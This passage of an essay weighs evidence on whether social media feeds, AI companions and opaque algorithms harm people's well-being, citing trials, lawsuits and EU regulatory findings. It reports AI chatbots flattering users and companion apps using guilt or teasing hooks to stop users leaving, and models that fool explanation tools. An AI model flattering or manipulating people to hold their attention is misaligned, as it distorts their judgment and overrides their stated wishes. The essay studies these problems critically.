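The loss premise also covers a deeper harm, in which feeds leave people less able to pay attention even after they put the phone down. Short videos are most often suspected of this. *Feeds, Feelings, and Focus* (Nguyen et al., 2025) combined 71 studies of short-video use with a total of 98,299 participants. People who used short videos more tended to do worse on measures of attention and self-control and, to a lesser extent, of mental health. The average correlation with cognitive measures was −0.34, which means that differences in short-video use statistically accounted for about 12% of the variation in cognitive scores.

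These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. Someone who finds it hard to concentrate may prefer fifteen-second clips to films, and someone who is anxious may scroll to calm down. The links were also stronger for compulsive use than for time spent. That fits the capture premise quite well, since an hour someone chose to spend may harm them less than an hour they couldn't stop. But questionnaires about compulsive use typically ask whether people have trouble stopping, which is itself a sign of poor self-control, so part of the link between the two may come from measuring nearly the same thing twice.

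If feeds were seriously damaging people's ability to concentrate, average scores on concentration tests should have fallen since smartphones arrived. *Is there a Flynn effect for attention?* (Andrzejewski, Zeilinger and Pietschnig, 2024) combined results from one such test, the d2, for over 21,000 people tested between 1990 and 2021. In the d2, people go through lines of letters and cross out every "d" that has two dashes. Adults' scores rose over the period. Children became faster but made more mistakes, with no clear change overall.

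This is strong evidence against a general collapse of adult attention, but it leaves room for smaller effects. Better schooling or more practice with tests may have raised scores by more than phones lowered them. The data also end in 2021, when many people had only recently taken up short video. The d2 takes less than five minutes and is done in a quiet room with a tester watching. It measures how well people can concentrate when they try, and someone who scores well may still spend hours watching clips at home.

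A phone may also distract people just by being nearby. *Phone in the Room, Mind on the Roam* (2025) reviews experiments on this effect. The first two found that people with their phones nearby had worse working memory and reasoning, even if they resisted checking them. Some later experiments confirmed this, while others found no effect or gave inconsistent results. Castelo and colleagues cite meta-analyses that found a small but real effect. If the effect is real, moving the phone to another room should remove it, so it is a poor example of lasting damage.

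For adults, then, there is better evidence that phones crowd out other activities than that they damage the ability to pay attention. If clips have only replaced the pensioner's calls to her sister, she can get the calls back by watching fewer clips, but if her ability to listen has weakened, she would still listen less well during those calls.

### What courts and regulators have found

The average effect can be small even if a few people are seriously harmed. Suppose an app made one user in a hundred worse off by two standard deviations, enough to make an average life miserable, and didn't affect anyone else. The average would fall by 0.02 standard deviations, which most experiments are too small to detect, whereas lawsuits consider such people individually.

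On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and Google to blame for the depression and anxiety of a young woman who had used social media compulsively as a small child, according to The Public's Radio's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $3 million* (2026). The final award was $6 million. Half was compensation and half was punitive damages, $2.1 million against Meta and $900,000 against YouTube, which Google owns, according to Law360's *Jury Returns Verdict Of $6M In 'Addiction' Trial Against Meta, YouTube* (2026). The suit alleged that the companies had failed to warn her of the risks that led to her addiction. Michigan Public's *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million* (2026) quotes a Google spokesman who said the case "misunderstands YouTube", which he called a streaming platform, not a social media site. A judge later refused to overturn the verdict. ABC News' *YouTube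 joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports that both companies had appealed by July.

The verdict is evidence that social media seriously harmed one child, because jurors who heard both sides concluded that it did. But a civil jury decides only whether a claim is more likely true than not, and it has no reason to estimate how many other children the same app has harmed or helped. A company can also be liable for failing to warn about a product that is good overall, just as a drug maker can be liable for not disclosing a side effect of a medicine that benefits most people who take it.

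In the largest case, a group of US states accused Meta of encouraging excessive use among children and teenagers, misleading the public about the risks and collecting data from children under 13. The trial began on 18 August 2026, and Meta settled eight days later. JURIST's *Meta agrees to court-enforced limits on teen social media use* (2026) puts the main agreement, with 47 states, at up to $17.1 billion and a separate one with Texas at over $1 billion. Under the main agreement, teenagers would generally get two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, and no access between midnight and six in the morning. A federal judge approved the deal, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*.

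The size of the payment shows how much Meta was willing to pay to end the litigation, but not whether the allegations were true, because nobody ruled on them. Part of the states' case rested on laws about advertising and children's data, as IAPP's *Meta, US attorneys general reach multibillion dollar settlement* notes, so the states could have won some claims without proving that feeds make lives worse. The new limits may be more informative than the lawsuit. If they end at a certain age, researchers can compare people just below and just above it.

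Some other sums in the news concern different dangers. The day before the Los Angeles verdict, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for failing to protect young users from child predators and for misleading consumers about safety, according to Michigan Public. A school district sued over the cost of a mental health crisis among pupils, but Meta, Snap, TikTok and YouTube all settled before trial. Claims Journal (2026) reports that Meta's terms remained undisclosed. Thousands of similar suits by individuals and school districts continue, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026). Jury selection in one of them, against Meta and Snap, began in late October, according to CBS News' *Jury selection begins in Meta and Snap trial*.

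European regulators have gone further than American courts by naming the recommender itself as part of the problem. In February 2026, in *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach*, the European Commission objected to TikTok's infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and "highly personalised recommender system". It said TikTok had not properly assessed how these features could harm users, and had disregarded signs of compulsive use such as how long minors spend on the app at night. It also found TikTok's screen-time tools too easy to dismiss. In July, the Commission made a similar preliminary finding against Meta, in *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach*.

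Both findings rest on the Digital Services Act, which requires large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. A company can break that law by assessing its risks poorly, even if no one has been harmed. The Commission drew on TikTok's internal data, existing research and interviews with experts, including specialists in behavioural addiction, and stressed that its findings did not prejudge the outcome. *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that TikTok called the findings "categorically false". TikTok could be fined up to 6% of its parent company's global turnover. Some lawyers also have doubts. Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026) argues that the finding against Meta makes more sense as strategy and symbolism, given its "contestable legal basis".

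In November the Commission told TikTok to change its main feed because of a "rabbit hole effect". Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026) reports that the Commission thinks the recommendation algorithm risks exposing children and vulnerable users to harmful content, a claim TikTok rejected as "fundamentally inaccurate". Milli and colleagues point to research in which YouTube viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other sites, although many people had earlier suspected the recommender of leading viewers step by step to political extremism. That research was about politics on YouTube, so it doesn't refute the Commission, but it shows why a regulator should check what users would have found without the recommender.

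Most of these cases concern children, so whatever they establish about a nine-year-old's ability to stop scrolling doesn't apply to a sixty-year-old woman.

### Weighing the benefits

People get substantial benefits from these apps. In the 2018 Facebook experiment, the median user wanted about $100 to stay off the platform for four weeks, and those who stayed off knew less about the news afterwards. A housebound person may have most of her friendships on Facebook. Leaving the platform improved well-being by 0.09 standard deviations. Weighing that gain against the benefits of staying, a defender of the apps can reasonably say that most users are about as well off with them as without them, or better off.

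The $100 probably overstates the benefit. Some of it reflects habit, because a person who can't easily stop will ask for more money to stop. Some of it may reflect the collective trap. Bursztyn and colleagues found that the average TikTok user would need $59 to quit while others stayed, but would pay $28 to have everyone quit. The same app can therefore look like a benefit or a harm, depending on whether the alternative is quitting alone or everyone quitting.

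A third alternative is the same app with a different ranking, which makes the balance premise easier to defend. A critic then has to show only that the harms of engagement optimisation outweigh the benefits it adds, whereas a critic who wants TikTok gone has to weigh the harms against everything people get from it, including the jokes and the pruning lessons. Milli and colleagues found that optimising for engagement made people like their tweets very slightly more, but also increased anger and lowered people's opinion of their political opponents. A ranking built on people's own answers would have its faults too, but the pensioner could still use the app to learn when to prune her roses.

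## Chatbots and companions that hold attention

A recommender can only pick from existing clips, whereas a chatbot writes each reply for one person, in answer to what she has just typed. If the pensioner tells it about a quarrel with her sister, it can ask how the quarrel began, take her side and bring the subject up again next week. Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Situating Vulnerability* that developers tune such systems to remember earlier exchanges and speak warmly, so that users feel they have a relationship with them. In their view, harm usually builds up over many conversations rather than coming from any one reply, for instance when constant agreement teaches someone to hear disagreement as a lack of care.

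In a survey of 2,028 British adults, a third had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, and 4% did so daily (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*). Most of these users turned to general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, and far fewer used companion apps such as Replika, which offer a simulated friend or partner.

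A chatbot could in one respect serve people's considered preferences better than a feed does, because the pensioner can tell it she wants to stop at ten past eight. Whether it helps her stop depends on what its developers trained it to do.

### Approval

Sycophancy means telling users what they want to hear, and developers can train it into a model by accident. After a language model has learned to produce text, developers score its answers with a set of reward signals and adjust the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this went wrong in April 2025, when an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the signal that had kept sycophancy in check. The new version validated people's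 doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but users in an A/B test seemed to like the new version, so OpenAI released it. The company began withdrawing the update within days.

Asking people what they thought made this product worse, even though it had seemed better than measuring how long they used it. This was probably because they answered right after reading a flattering reply. They might have given a different rating the next morning.

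Sycophancy extends beyond one bad update. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested 11 models and found that they affirmed users' actions about 50% more than people did. One set of questions came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly. The set included 2,000 posts in which forum users had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models on average cleared the poster in 51% of them. Forum users hear only one side and can be mistaken too, so this figure only measures how often the models disagreed with them.

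In an experiment with 800 people, each participant discussed a real conflict from their own life with either a sycophantic chatbot or one that did not automatically take their side. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot came away about 25% more convinced that they had been right and 10% less willing to make amends. They also rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again.

One conversation with a sycophantic chatbot may not matter much if a friend corrects the user the next day, so Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) ran a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans for *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. Some had twelve conversations about personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, and the rest used no chatbot. Participants who used the sycophantic version became less satisfied with their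 real-world social interactions than those who used the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale, though they didn't spend less time with other people. The researchers attribute the drop to participants comparing other people with the chatbot, since they felt almost as well understood by it as by the people in their lives.

The difference is small, and the researchers chose topics on which flattery could do damage, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Ruan and colleagues also note that the reported results mostly compare sycophantic AI with neutral AI, even though the trial included a group without a chatbot. The trial is therefore evidence against flattery, but leaves open whether people would be better off with no chatbot. It does add to the loss premise, because the pensioner could keep ringing her sister every Sunday but enjoy the calls less.

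Letting users choose the chatbot's style may not help. When Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people try all three versions without labels, 54.6% picked the sycophantic one. Those who picked it tended to say it understood them best and was easy to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice.

### Affection

Kirk and colleagues tested simulated affection more directly. They found a direction in the internal activity of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, that they could strengthen or reverse to make the model warmer or colder. The warm versions produced jokes, statements of feeling and claims of having had experiences. Each of the 2,028 British adults in the study talked to one of five versions for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

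In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points. The gap in attachment, however, widened slightly over the month, with people who had warm versions reporting an average of 6 points more sadness when conversations ended. They also became more interested in having an AI companion in future. Moderate warmth had the strongest effects, while the warmest version put people off.

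Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it, since a smoker who no longer enjoys cigarettes may still crave them. In a study by Kirk and colleagues, about 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The researchers estimate that for every 23 people who use a warm version instead of a cold one, one more will show this pattern. Among people who also discuss emotional matters, they estimate one more for every 11.

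This comes close to what Kleinberg and colleagues call moreishness, but it doesn't establish attention capture, because nobody asked the participants whether, on reflection, they wanted the habit. Sadness at parting is also weak evidence of harm, since people feel it at the end of a good holiday. The finding matters more for training, because developers usually collect ratings after short conversations, when warmth is most appealing. Kirk and colleagues conclude that such ratings overstate how much people will approve of the warmth later.

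### Goodbyes

A chatbot can also prolong a conversation by ending its replies with a question or an offer. An offer such as "Shall I draft the letter to your sister?" may be just what a user needs, but the same technique looks worse after she has said goodnight.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested how six companion apps respond when a user says goodbye. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, exchanged four pairs of messages with a companion and then said goodbye. On five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used guilt, curiosity or pressure to keep the user there. The sixth app, a well-being app called Flourish, never did this.

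De Freitas and colleagues call these replies emotional manipulation, a term whose definition philosophers dispute. Real users will see them in fewer than 37% of conversations, because many people leave without saying goodbye. In three sets of real conversations, between 12% and 23% contained a goodbye. If both rates held everywhere, such replies would appear in roughly 4% to 9% of conversations. They would be more common in long conversations, where people say goodbye more often.

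To test whether the replies work, the researchers had 1,161 adults chat with an AI companion for fifteen minutes and then say goodbye, to which it responded either neutrally or with one of five tactics. In another experiment, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and said how likely they would be to stop using the app.

| Reply to the goodbye | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to quit (0–100) |
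|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 16 | 46 |
| Hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 | 43 |
| Role-played grab of the user's arm | 63 | 74 |
| Demand for an answer | 55 | 60 |
| Surprise at leaving so soon | 43 | 48 |
| Plea not to be abandoned | 42 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure is up to 14 times more engagement, but the most effective tactic added less than a minute and a half to conversations. Curiosity explained that tactic's success. Anger explained some of the extra messages that people sent after the other tactics, and enjoyment explained none of the extra engagement. In a sample of the conversations that continued, three-quarters of people said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed to be polite.

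This fits the definition of attention capture better than most findings about feeds, because the user has said that she wants to leave. The experiment is a less clear case, since the software told participants when to say goodbye and some may have been happy to continue. The results in the last column may be more worrying than how long people stayed. Clingy replies made people want to quit the app, which gives a company a reason to remove them, but replies that hinted at a secret kept people longest and had no downside for the company that the researchers could detect.

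### Do chatbots make people lonelier?

The best-known trial is in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Fang, Liu and colleagues asked people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned participants to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an engaging one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. Of 2,539 recruits, 981 finished.

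People used the engaging voice for 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 5.6 for the neutral voice and 4.4 for text. Among people who spent the same amount of time, those with either voice were slightly less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than those who typed. Personal conversations left people slightly lonelier than open-ended ones, but also less dependent. The effects on loneliness were tiny, at most 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. Adjusting for time also makes them harder to interpret, because the type of chatbot affected how long people used it.

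News reports about such research tend to focus on a different result, which is only a correlation. People who chose to spend more time with the chatbot ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for differences at the start. The chatbot may have caused this, or people who were having a bad month may have talked to it more. The trial also can't show whether ChatGPT made people lonelier on average, because everyone in it used ChatGPT. Participants overall became slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less, which the researchers say may be due to holidays or the season.

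Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) studied ordinary use in a companion study, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*. They ran automatic classifiers over more than three million conversations to look for signs such as affection or a search for support. Most of the roughly 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode showed any given sign rarely or never, but a small number showed some signs in over half of their conversations. As with social media, a small average effect could hide a large effect on these few people.

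There is also evidence that companions help. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experiments in which talking to a companion temporarily reduced loneliness, particularly when users felt heard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a 21-day trial in which 183 people either chatted with a companion every day or played word games. The companion had no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, and four weeks later the word games were more habit-forming than the companion. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, warm versions improved people's mood straight after a conversation but did not improve their emotional or social health over the month.

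These results are compatible if a conversation brings relief that soon wears off. With longer use, the findings are worse. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being through reduced contact with people. But the link could also arise because lonely people are more likely to seek out a companion. It needs support from a trial that lasts longer than a month.

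### What companies earn from long conversations

A company that charges a flat monthly fee earns the same revenue whether a subscriber chats for ten minutes or ten hours, but ten hours costs it more in computing. It therefore has a reason to keep conversations short and useful, as long as subscribers renew. De Freitas and colleagues think subscriptions still reward engagement, because engaged customers stay subscribed longer.

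In their own figures, the apps that carried advertising did not consistently try to hold users more often than those without it. PolyBuzz and Talkie, which carried advertising, tried to hold users after 59% and 57% of goodbyes. Chai also carried advertising but tried to hold users after only 14%. Replika and Character.ai, which had none, did so after 31% and 27%. Five apps are too few to separate the effect of advertising from the effects of other differences between them.

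Advertising has since reached ChatGPT, the most widely used chatbot. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) says that 1.2 billion people use ChatGPT each week and that its ads, launched about eight months earlier, would now run in 89 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that advertising helps pay for free access and is one source of income alongside subscriptions and business sales. By December, ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026), although that followed a Cyber Monday spike. That rate is about $2.50 a year for each weekly user.

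Ruan and colleagues worry that advertising strengthens the motive to keep people talking. Each exchange is another chance to show an ad and reveals more about what the user might buy. Osmundson (2026), in *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, reports that ChatGPT's ad system uses a language model to interpret what someone wants over several turns of a conversation. But advertisers pay for likely customers, and a three-minute conversation about washing machines is probably worth more to them than an hour-long one about grief. Advertising may therefore do more to steer conversations towards shopping than to lengthen them.

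None of this shows that OpenAI trains ChatGPT to prolong conversations, but the company's account of the 2025 update lists "usage patterns" among the measures in its A/B tests. If more use brings in more advertising money, the company has a stronger reason to release whichever version people use more, even if nobody sets out to make the model keep people talking.

### Generated videos and assistants that save attention

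AI can also make the clips in a feed. If the pensioner lingers over collapsing cakes, an ordinary recommender can show her only the clips that people have filmed, whereas a generator could produce a hundred more, each slightly closer to whatever held her attention last time. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, a company could then raise moreishness directly instead of searching a catalogue for moreish clips. It could also generate a two-minute lesson on her own variety of rose. And people may tire of clips that no friend has made or seen, since part of TikTok's appeal is that everyone else is on it. Experiments could test which of these effects is stronger.

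The same technology can also save attention. Simon's test was whether a system takes in more information than it puts out. Suppose the pensioner gets forty messages a day and spends a minute on each. An assistant that reads them all and gives her a five-minute summary saves her thirty-five minutes, or twenty-five if she spends ten checking that it missed nothing. If it then suggests three topics to explore, she can easily spend the time she saved on those.

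Such an assistant saves her attention by reading her post for her, whereas a feed is designed to hold it. It doesn't need to be charming. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, people found the cold versions just as helpful as the warm ones and liked them better as the weeks went by. But screening has risks. A tool that hides a dull circular can also hide a letter from her sister, and deciding what she sees gives the assistant some power over what she chooses.

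### Four hours a day with a companion

Suppose a retired bus driver who lives alone talks to a companion app for four hours a day. He knows it is software. He has thought about the habit, his daughter has argued with him about it, and he wants to keep it. By the definition used here, the app has not captured his attention unless it led him to approve of the habit.

Kirk and colleagues found that a month with a warm chatbot increased people's interest in AI companionship, so his wish for it is partly a result of using it. Friendships and choirs also make people want more of them, so a better check would be whether he still wants the habit after two weeks without it, and whether he can end a conversation when he means to. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) mentions research that identified "satisfied dependents", users who are less lonely but also score higher on problematic use. He may be one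 of them. A less satisfied user in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) describes feeling sad about venting to an AI because they had no one else to talk to.

We can learn little about him from the trials, because their participants mostly talked for only a few minutes a day. Even the heaviest user in the study by Fang and colleagues averaged 28 minutes a day, and nobody has randomly assigned lonely people to talk to a chatbot for four hours a day.

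A hedonist would ask how the user feels over the whole week, and might well approve. So might a desire theorist, if the user still approves of using the app after the fortnight's break. An objective list theorist who values friendship would find something missing. Ruan and colleagues point out that a chatbot has no fears or memories of its own to share and makes no sacrifices. It will also never need his help. Yet this is a loss only if the app keeps him from people who would need him. He has lost friendship if he stopped going to a lunch club where people saved him a seat, but not if he would otherwise have spent those four hours watching television.

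*The Code That Binds Us* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) judges relationships with AI assistants by benefit, flourishing, autonomy and care. One risk it identifies is that users come to depend on a product whose maker has no adequate commitment to their needs. This is the strongest objection in his case, and it holds on all three theories of well-being. De Freitas and colleagues recall that users reported something like grief when Replika removed its erotic role-play feature. A company can change his companion overnight or go bankrupt, and he stands to lose more as the companion fills more of his day.

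His daughter would probably do more good by getting him back to the lunch club than by limiting him to an hour on the app. Xu and colleagues argue that blanket restrictions take support away from isolated people without giving them any human company, and push some of them towards products with fewer safeguards.

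## Whether AI makes the world incomprehensible

The retired bus driver can delete his companion app if an update makes its replies colder, but the pensioner cannot delete the software that sets her car insurance premium. She never installed or saw it, and this year her premium rose by £140 although she made no claim. Insurers, banks and public offices use software like this on people who may not know it exists, so even someone who never looks at a screen can stop understanding why things happen to them.

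### Knowing, trusting and understanding

The pensioner knows that her premium went up. If a reliable clerk tells her the reason is "postcode risk", she also knows, in a thin sense, why. But she still can't say what postcode risk is, whether moving two streets away would help, or whether her neighbour faces the same rise. Understanding means grasping how things depend on one another, and it shows in what a person can do. Alison Hills argues in *Understanding Why* (2016) that someone who understands why something is so can follow an explanation, restate it in her own words and apply the same reasoning to a similar case.

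Trusting an expert gives people facts without this understanding, and that is usually worthwhile. A patient can take a blood-pressure tablet on her doctor's advice without knowing pharmacology, but she needs some reason to think that the doctor is competent, that somebody has checked the drug, and that mistakes will come to light. AI could therefore leave people worse off by reducing what they understand themselves, or by removing their grounds for trusting others to understand on their behalf.

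Opacity depends on the person, since a pricing formula that baffles a pensioner may be clear to an actuary. Jenna Burrell (2016), in *How the machine 'thinks'*, traces the opacity of algorithms to three sources: secrecy, lack of expertise and the nature of machine learning. An insurer may hide its formula from competitors, or from customers who would use it to get a lower price. If it published the code, most customers still couldn't read it. Some formulas produced by machine learning are hard to follow even for the people who built them.

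Two ways of setting a car insurance premium show why. An insurer using an old-fashioned table might charge everyone £400, plus £60 in a risky postcode and £1 for every hundred miles driven. Customers can easily see what they are paying for. An insurer might instead train a model on millions of past policies and end up with hundreds of small rules whose effects depend on one another. Having a garage might take £30 off for someone who drives over 6,000 miles a year, but add £10 for someone who drives less and lives near a station. An engineer can trace the calculation for one customer, but may be unable to condense hundreds of rules into a reason short enough for a person to grasp. Burrell makes a similar point about a spam filter that gives each word a weight. Some ordinary words count towards spam, and reading the weights one at a time doesn't reveal why.

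These sources need different remedies. A law can force an insurer to disclose its formula, and a customer can take the formula to an expert, but neither helps much if even experts can't follow the formula. Many complaints about "black boxes" are mainly about secrecy, which companies practised long before they used machine learning.

### Pigeons and credit scores

*Escaping Skinner's Box* (Danaher, 2019) starts with an experiment from the late 1940s, in which the psychologist B. F. Skinner put pigeons in boxes and fed them at times unrelated to what they did. The birds flapped, danced in circles and hopped on one foot, as though this brought the food. Skinner thought they had become superstitious.

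Danaher thinks that people, rather than AI, are increasingly the ones inside the black box, receiving scores and prompts without knowing what produces them. His example is credit scoring. Often neither the loan officer nor the applicant knows the reason for a score, yet the applicant has to live by it. Websites offer her dubious advice on raising it. Danaher argues that if she follows the advice, she is not so different from a pigeon flapping its wings, and he calls such behaviour techno-superstition.

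The evidence from pigeons is shaky. *Superstitious Behavior*, from the You On AI Field Guide, mentions a 1971 reanalysis in which John Staddon and Virginia Simmelhag argued that the birds were doing what pigeons naturally do between feeds. That matters little for Danaher's point about people. A larger problem is that borrowers do affect their scores. Paying bills on time generally helps, and American law requires a lender who refuses credit to give the main reasons. A borrower therefore knows more than a pigeon does, and only the beliefs she adds to that partial knowledge can be superstition.

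There is some evidence that people fill such gaps with false beliefs. Eslami, Rickman and colleagues (2015), in *"I always assumed that I wasn't really that close to [her]"*, interviewed 40 Facebook users and found that more than half didn't know that software chose which posts they saw. When a friend's posts didn't appear, some had assumed the friend was responsible and concluded that they weren't close. If a ranking formula led the pensioner to believe this about her sister, she would be wrong about something that matters far more to her than a credit score. However, a one-sentence explanation would have corrected her.

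Danaher says that either designers can give people more controls and explanations, or people can stop taking part and leave the machines to do what they do best. He prefers the second response. That may suit a loan officer, who could spend her life on something better than approving a computer's decisions, but it doesn't suit the applicant, who needs the loan.

### What understanding is good for

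The case against opaque AI rests on these premises:

1. **Value premise.** Understanding what shapes one's life matters for its own sake, for acting well and for contesting decisions.
2. **Opacity premise.** AI reduces that understanding.
3. **Explanation premise.** Explanations of AI systems do not restore it.
4. **Balance premise.** What people gain from the systems does not make up for the loss.

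An objective list theorist who counts knowledge as a good can accept that understanding matters for its own sake, though she may doubt that understanding an insurer's formula adds much to anyone's life. Hedonists and most desire theorists will want to know what it is for. One answer is that it helps people act. If the pensioner knew that mileage accounted for most of the £140, she could take the bus to her sister's. (Being able to plan in this way is also part of autonomy on the philosopher Joseph Raz's account.)

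Kate Vredenburgh gives another answer in *The Right to Explanation* (2022). She thinks people have an interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, and that this gives them a right to explanations from institutions that hold power over them and that they can't easily avoid. Before a decision, they need to know the rules so they can pursue their goals under them. Afterwards, they need to know how the institution applied the rules so they can spot a mistake or an injustice. Suppose the insurer has recorded a neighbour's crash under the pensioner's name. If a letter told her that "your accident in March" had raised the price, she would see the error at once, but without the letter she would probably pay the higher price.

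A right of this kind doesn't require anyone to understand a model's inner workings. In February 2025 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that an Austrian woman who had been refused a €10-a-month phone contract after an automated credit check was entitled to know which of her data the check had used and how, in terms she could follow. Giving her a complex formula would not be enough, but telling her how different data would have changed the result might be.

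Someone else's understanding may also protect the pensioner better than her own. A regulator who examines a hundred thousand premiums can notice that widows pay more, which no widow could discover from her own letter. But the regulator may never open the pensioner's file, and would then miss an error that only she could recognize, such as a record of an accident in March that she never had.

### Weber's streetcar passenger

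In his 1917 lecture *Science as a Vocation*, the sociologist Max Weber observed that someone riding a streetcar has no idea how it moves unless he is a physicist. He can count on the streetcar and plan his day around it without knowing. Weber thought modern people know no more about the conditions they live under than their ancestors did, but believe that "if one but wished one could learn it at any time" and that no mysterious forces are at work. He called this the disenchantment of the world. Danaher jokes that AI will re-enchant it. Tech Policy Press' *We Aren't Ready to Live in a World of Algorithmic Enchantment* also likens life among algorithms to the pre-modern world described by the philosopher Charles Taylor, whose inhabitants felt open to inexplicable forces.

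The streetcar passenger challenges the value premise because he can live very well without understanding the streetcar, his bank or his kidneys. Nobody understands more than a small part of what shapes their life. A defender of the premise has to fall back on a weaker claim, something like Weber's assurance that the systems people rely on should work dependably and that an explanation should be available to anyone who needs one. People most need an explanation when a system singles them out. A streetcar normally stops for everyone, so a man would want to know why if it drove past him every morning and picked up his neighbour.

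He is a problem for the opacity premise too, since people lived with many things they didn't understand long before AI. But AI might take away the assurance that one could learn the explanation. If a pricing formula is secret, somebody still knows the explanation, and a court could order them to give it. If it is merely technical, the pensioner could in principle take a course. But if even its own engineers can't condense the formula into reasons, that assurance may be false. They can tell her that they trained the model to predict claims, and they can reproduce her £140 to the penny, but there may be nothing more specific than the general purpose, short of the arithmetic itself, that anyone could tell her.

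Even so, the assurance was never quite true. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before John Vane showed in 1971 how it works. People could reasonably expect science to explain it eventually, and it did. But an insurer may replace its pricing model every few months, so an explanation that takes researchers years would describe a model no longer in use. I think this is the strongest support Weber's example gives the opacity premise, and it applies only to some AI systems.

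### Do explanations help people use AI well?

Danaher's main evidence that explanations fail comes from a study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen. For *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making* (2019), they recruited people online to estimate risks with an algorithm's help, such as whether a defendant awaiting trial would fail to appear in court or whether a borrower would default. Danaher picks out four of the conditions they compared:

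| What participants received | What happened |
|---|---|
| The algorithm's score | More accurate than people working alone |
| The score, after making their own estimate first | More accurate than people working alone |
| The score with an explanation of it | Accuracy held up, but only as far as people deferred more to the algorithm |
| The score, with feedback on real outcomes | People grew overconfident, more biased and less accurate |

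Green and Chen also found that participants could not judge the algorithm's accuracy or their own under any of the conditions tested. Danaher concludes that the more transparent a system seems, the more its users either make its results worse or give up their own role in producing them, though he warns against extrapolating from one study.

His reading is a little harsh on explanations. Feedback on how past cases turned out made people less accurate, but that is different from an explanation of how a score was produced. Deferring to an algorithm that predicts better than you do may also be sensible. The participants were untrained, and nobody tested whether the explanation had taught them anything.

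In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues had people judge the tone of reviews and answer law-school admission questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. Explanations made people more likely to accept the system's answer whether it was right or wrong. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found the same when 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. Participants relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources or when its explanation contradicted itself. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments and found no clear evidence that explanations helped people and AI perform better together.

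Explanations can help people catch an AI's mistakes when they make its answers easy to check. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2023), Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues asked people to find the way out of mazes with help from an AI that was sometimes wrong. An explanation that let people check the route quickly made them less likely to accept a wrong answer in hard mazes, but it made little difference in easy ones because people could solve those about as fast as they could read the explanation.

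The pensioner could never work out her own premium, but she can immediately check the letter's claim that she had an accident in March. The explanation premise is therefore stronger for a loan officer who has to decide whether a score is right than for a customer who wants to check the company's facts. The letter must also be honest about the reasons for her premium. In *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), Slack, Hilgard and colleagues built models that discriminated by race while two popular explanation tools attributed their decisions to harmless factors.

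### Accuracy without reasons

People may be better off accepting some opacity in exchange for better results. In *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019), Alex John London argues that medicine has always worked this way, and that careful testing matters more than explaining why a treatment works. Suppose one system for reading scans misses 5 cancers in 100 and can't give reasons, while a checklist any doctor can follow misses 10. Most patients would choose the system, on any of the three theories of well-being.

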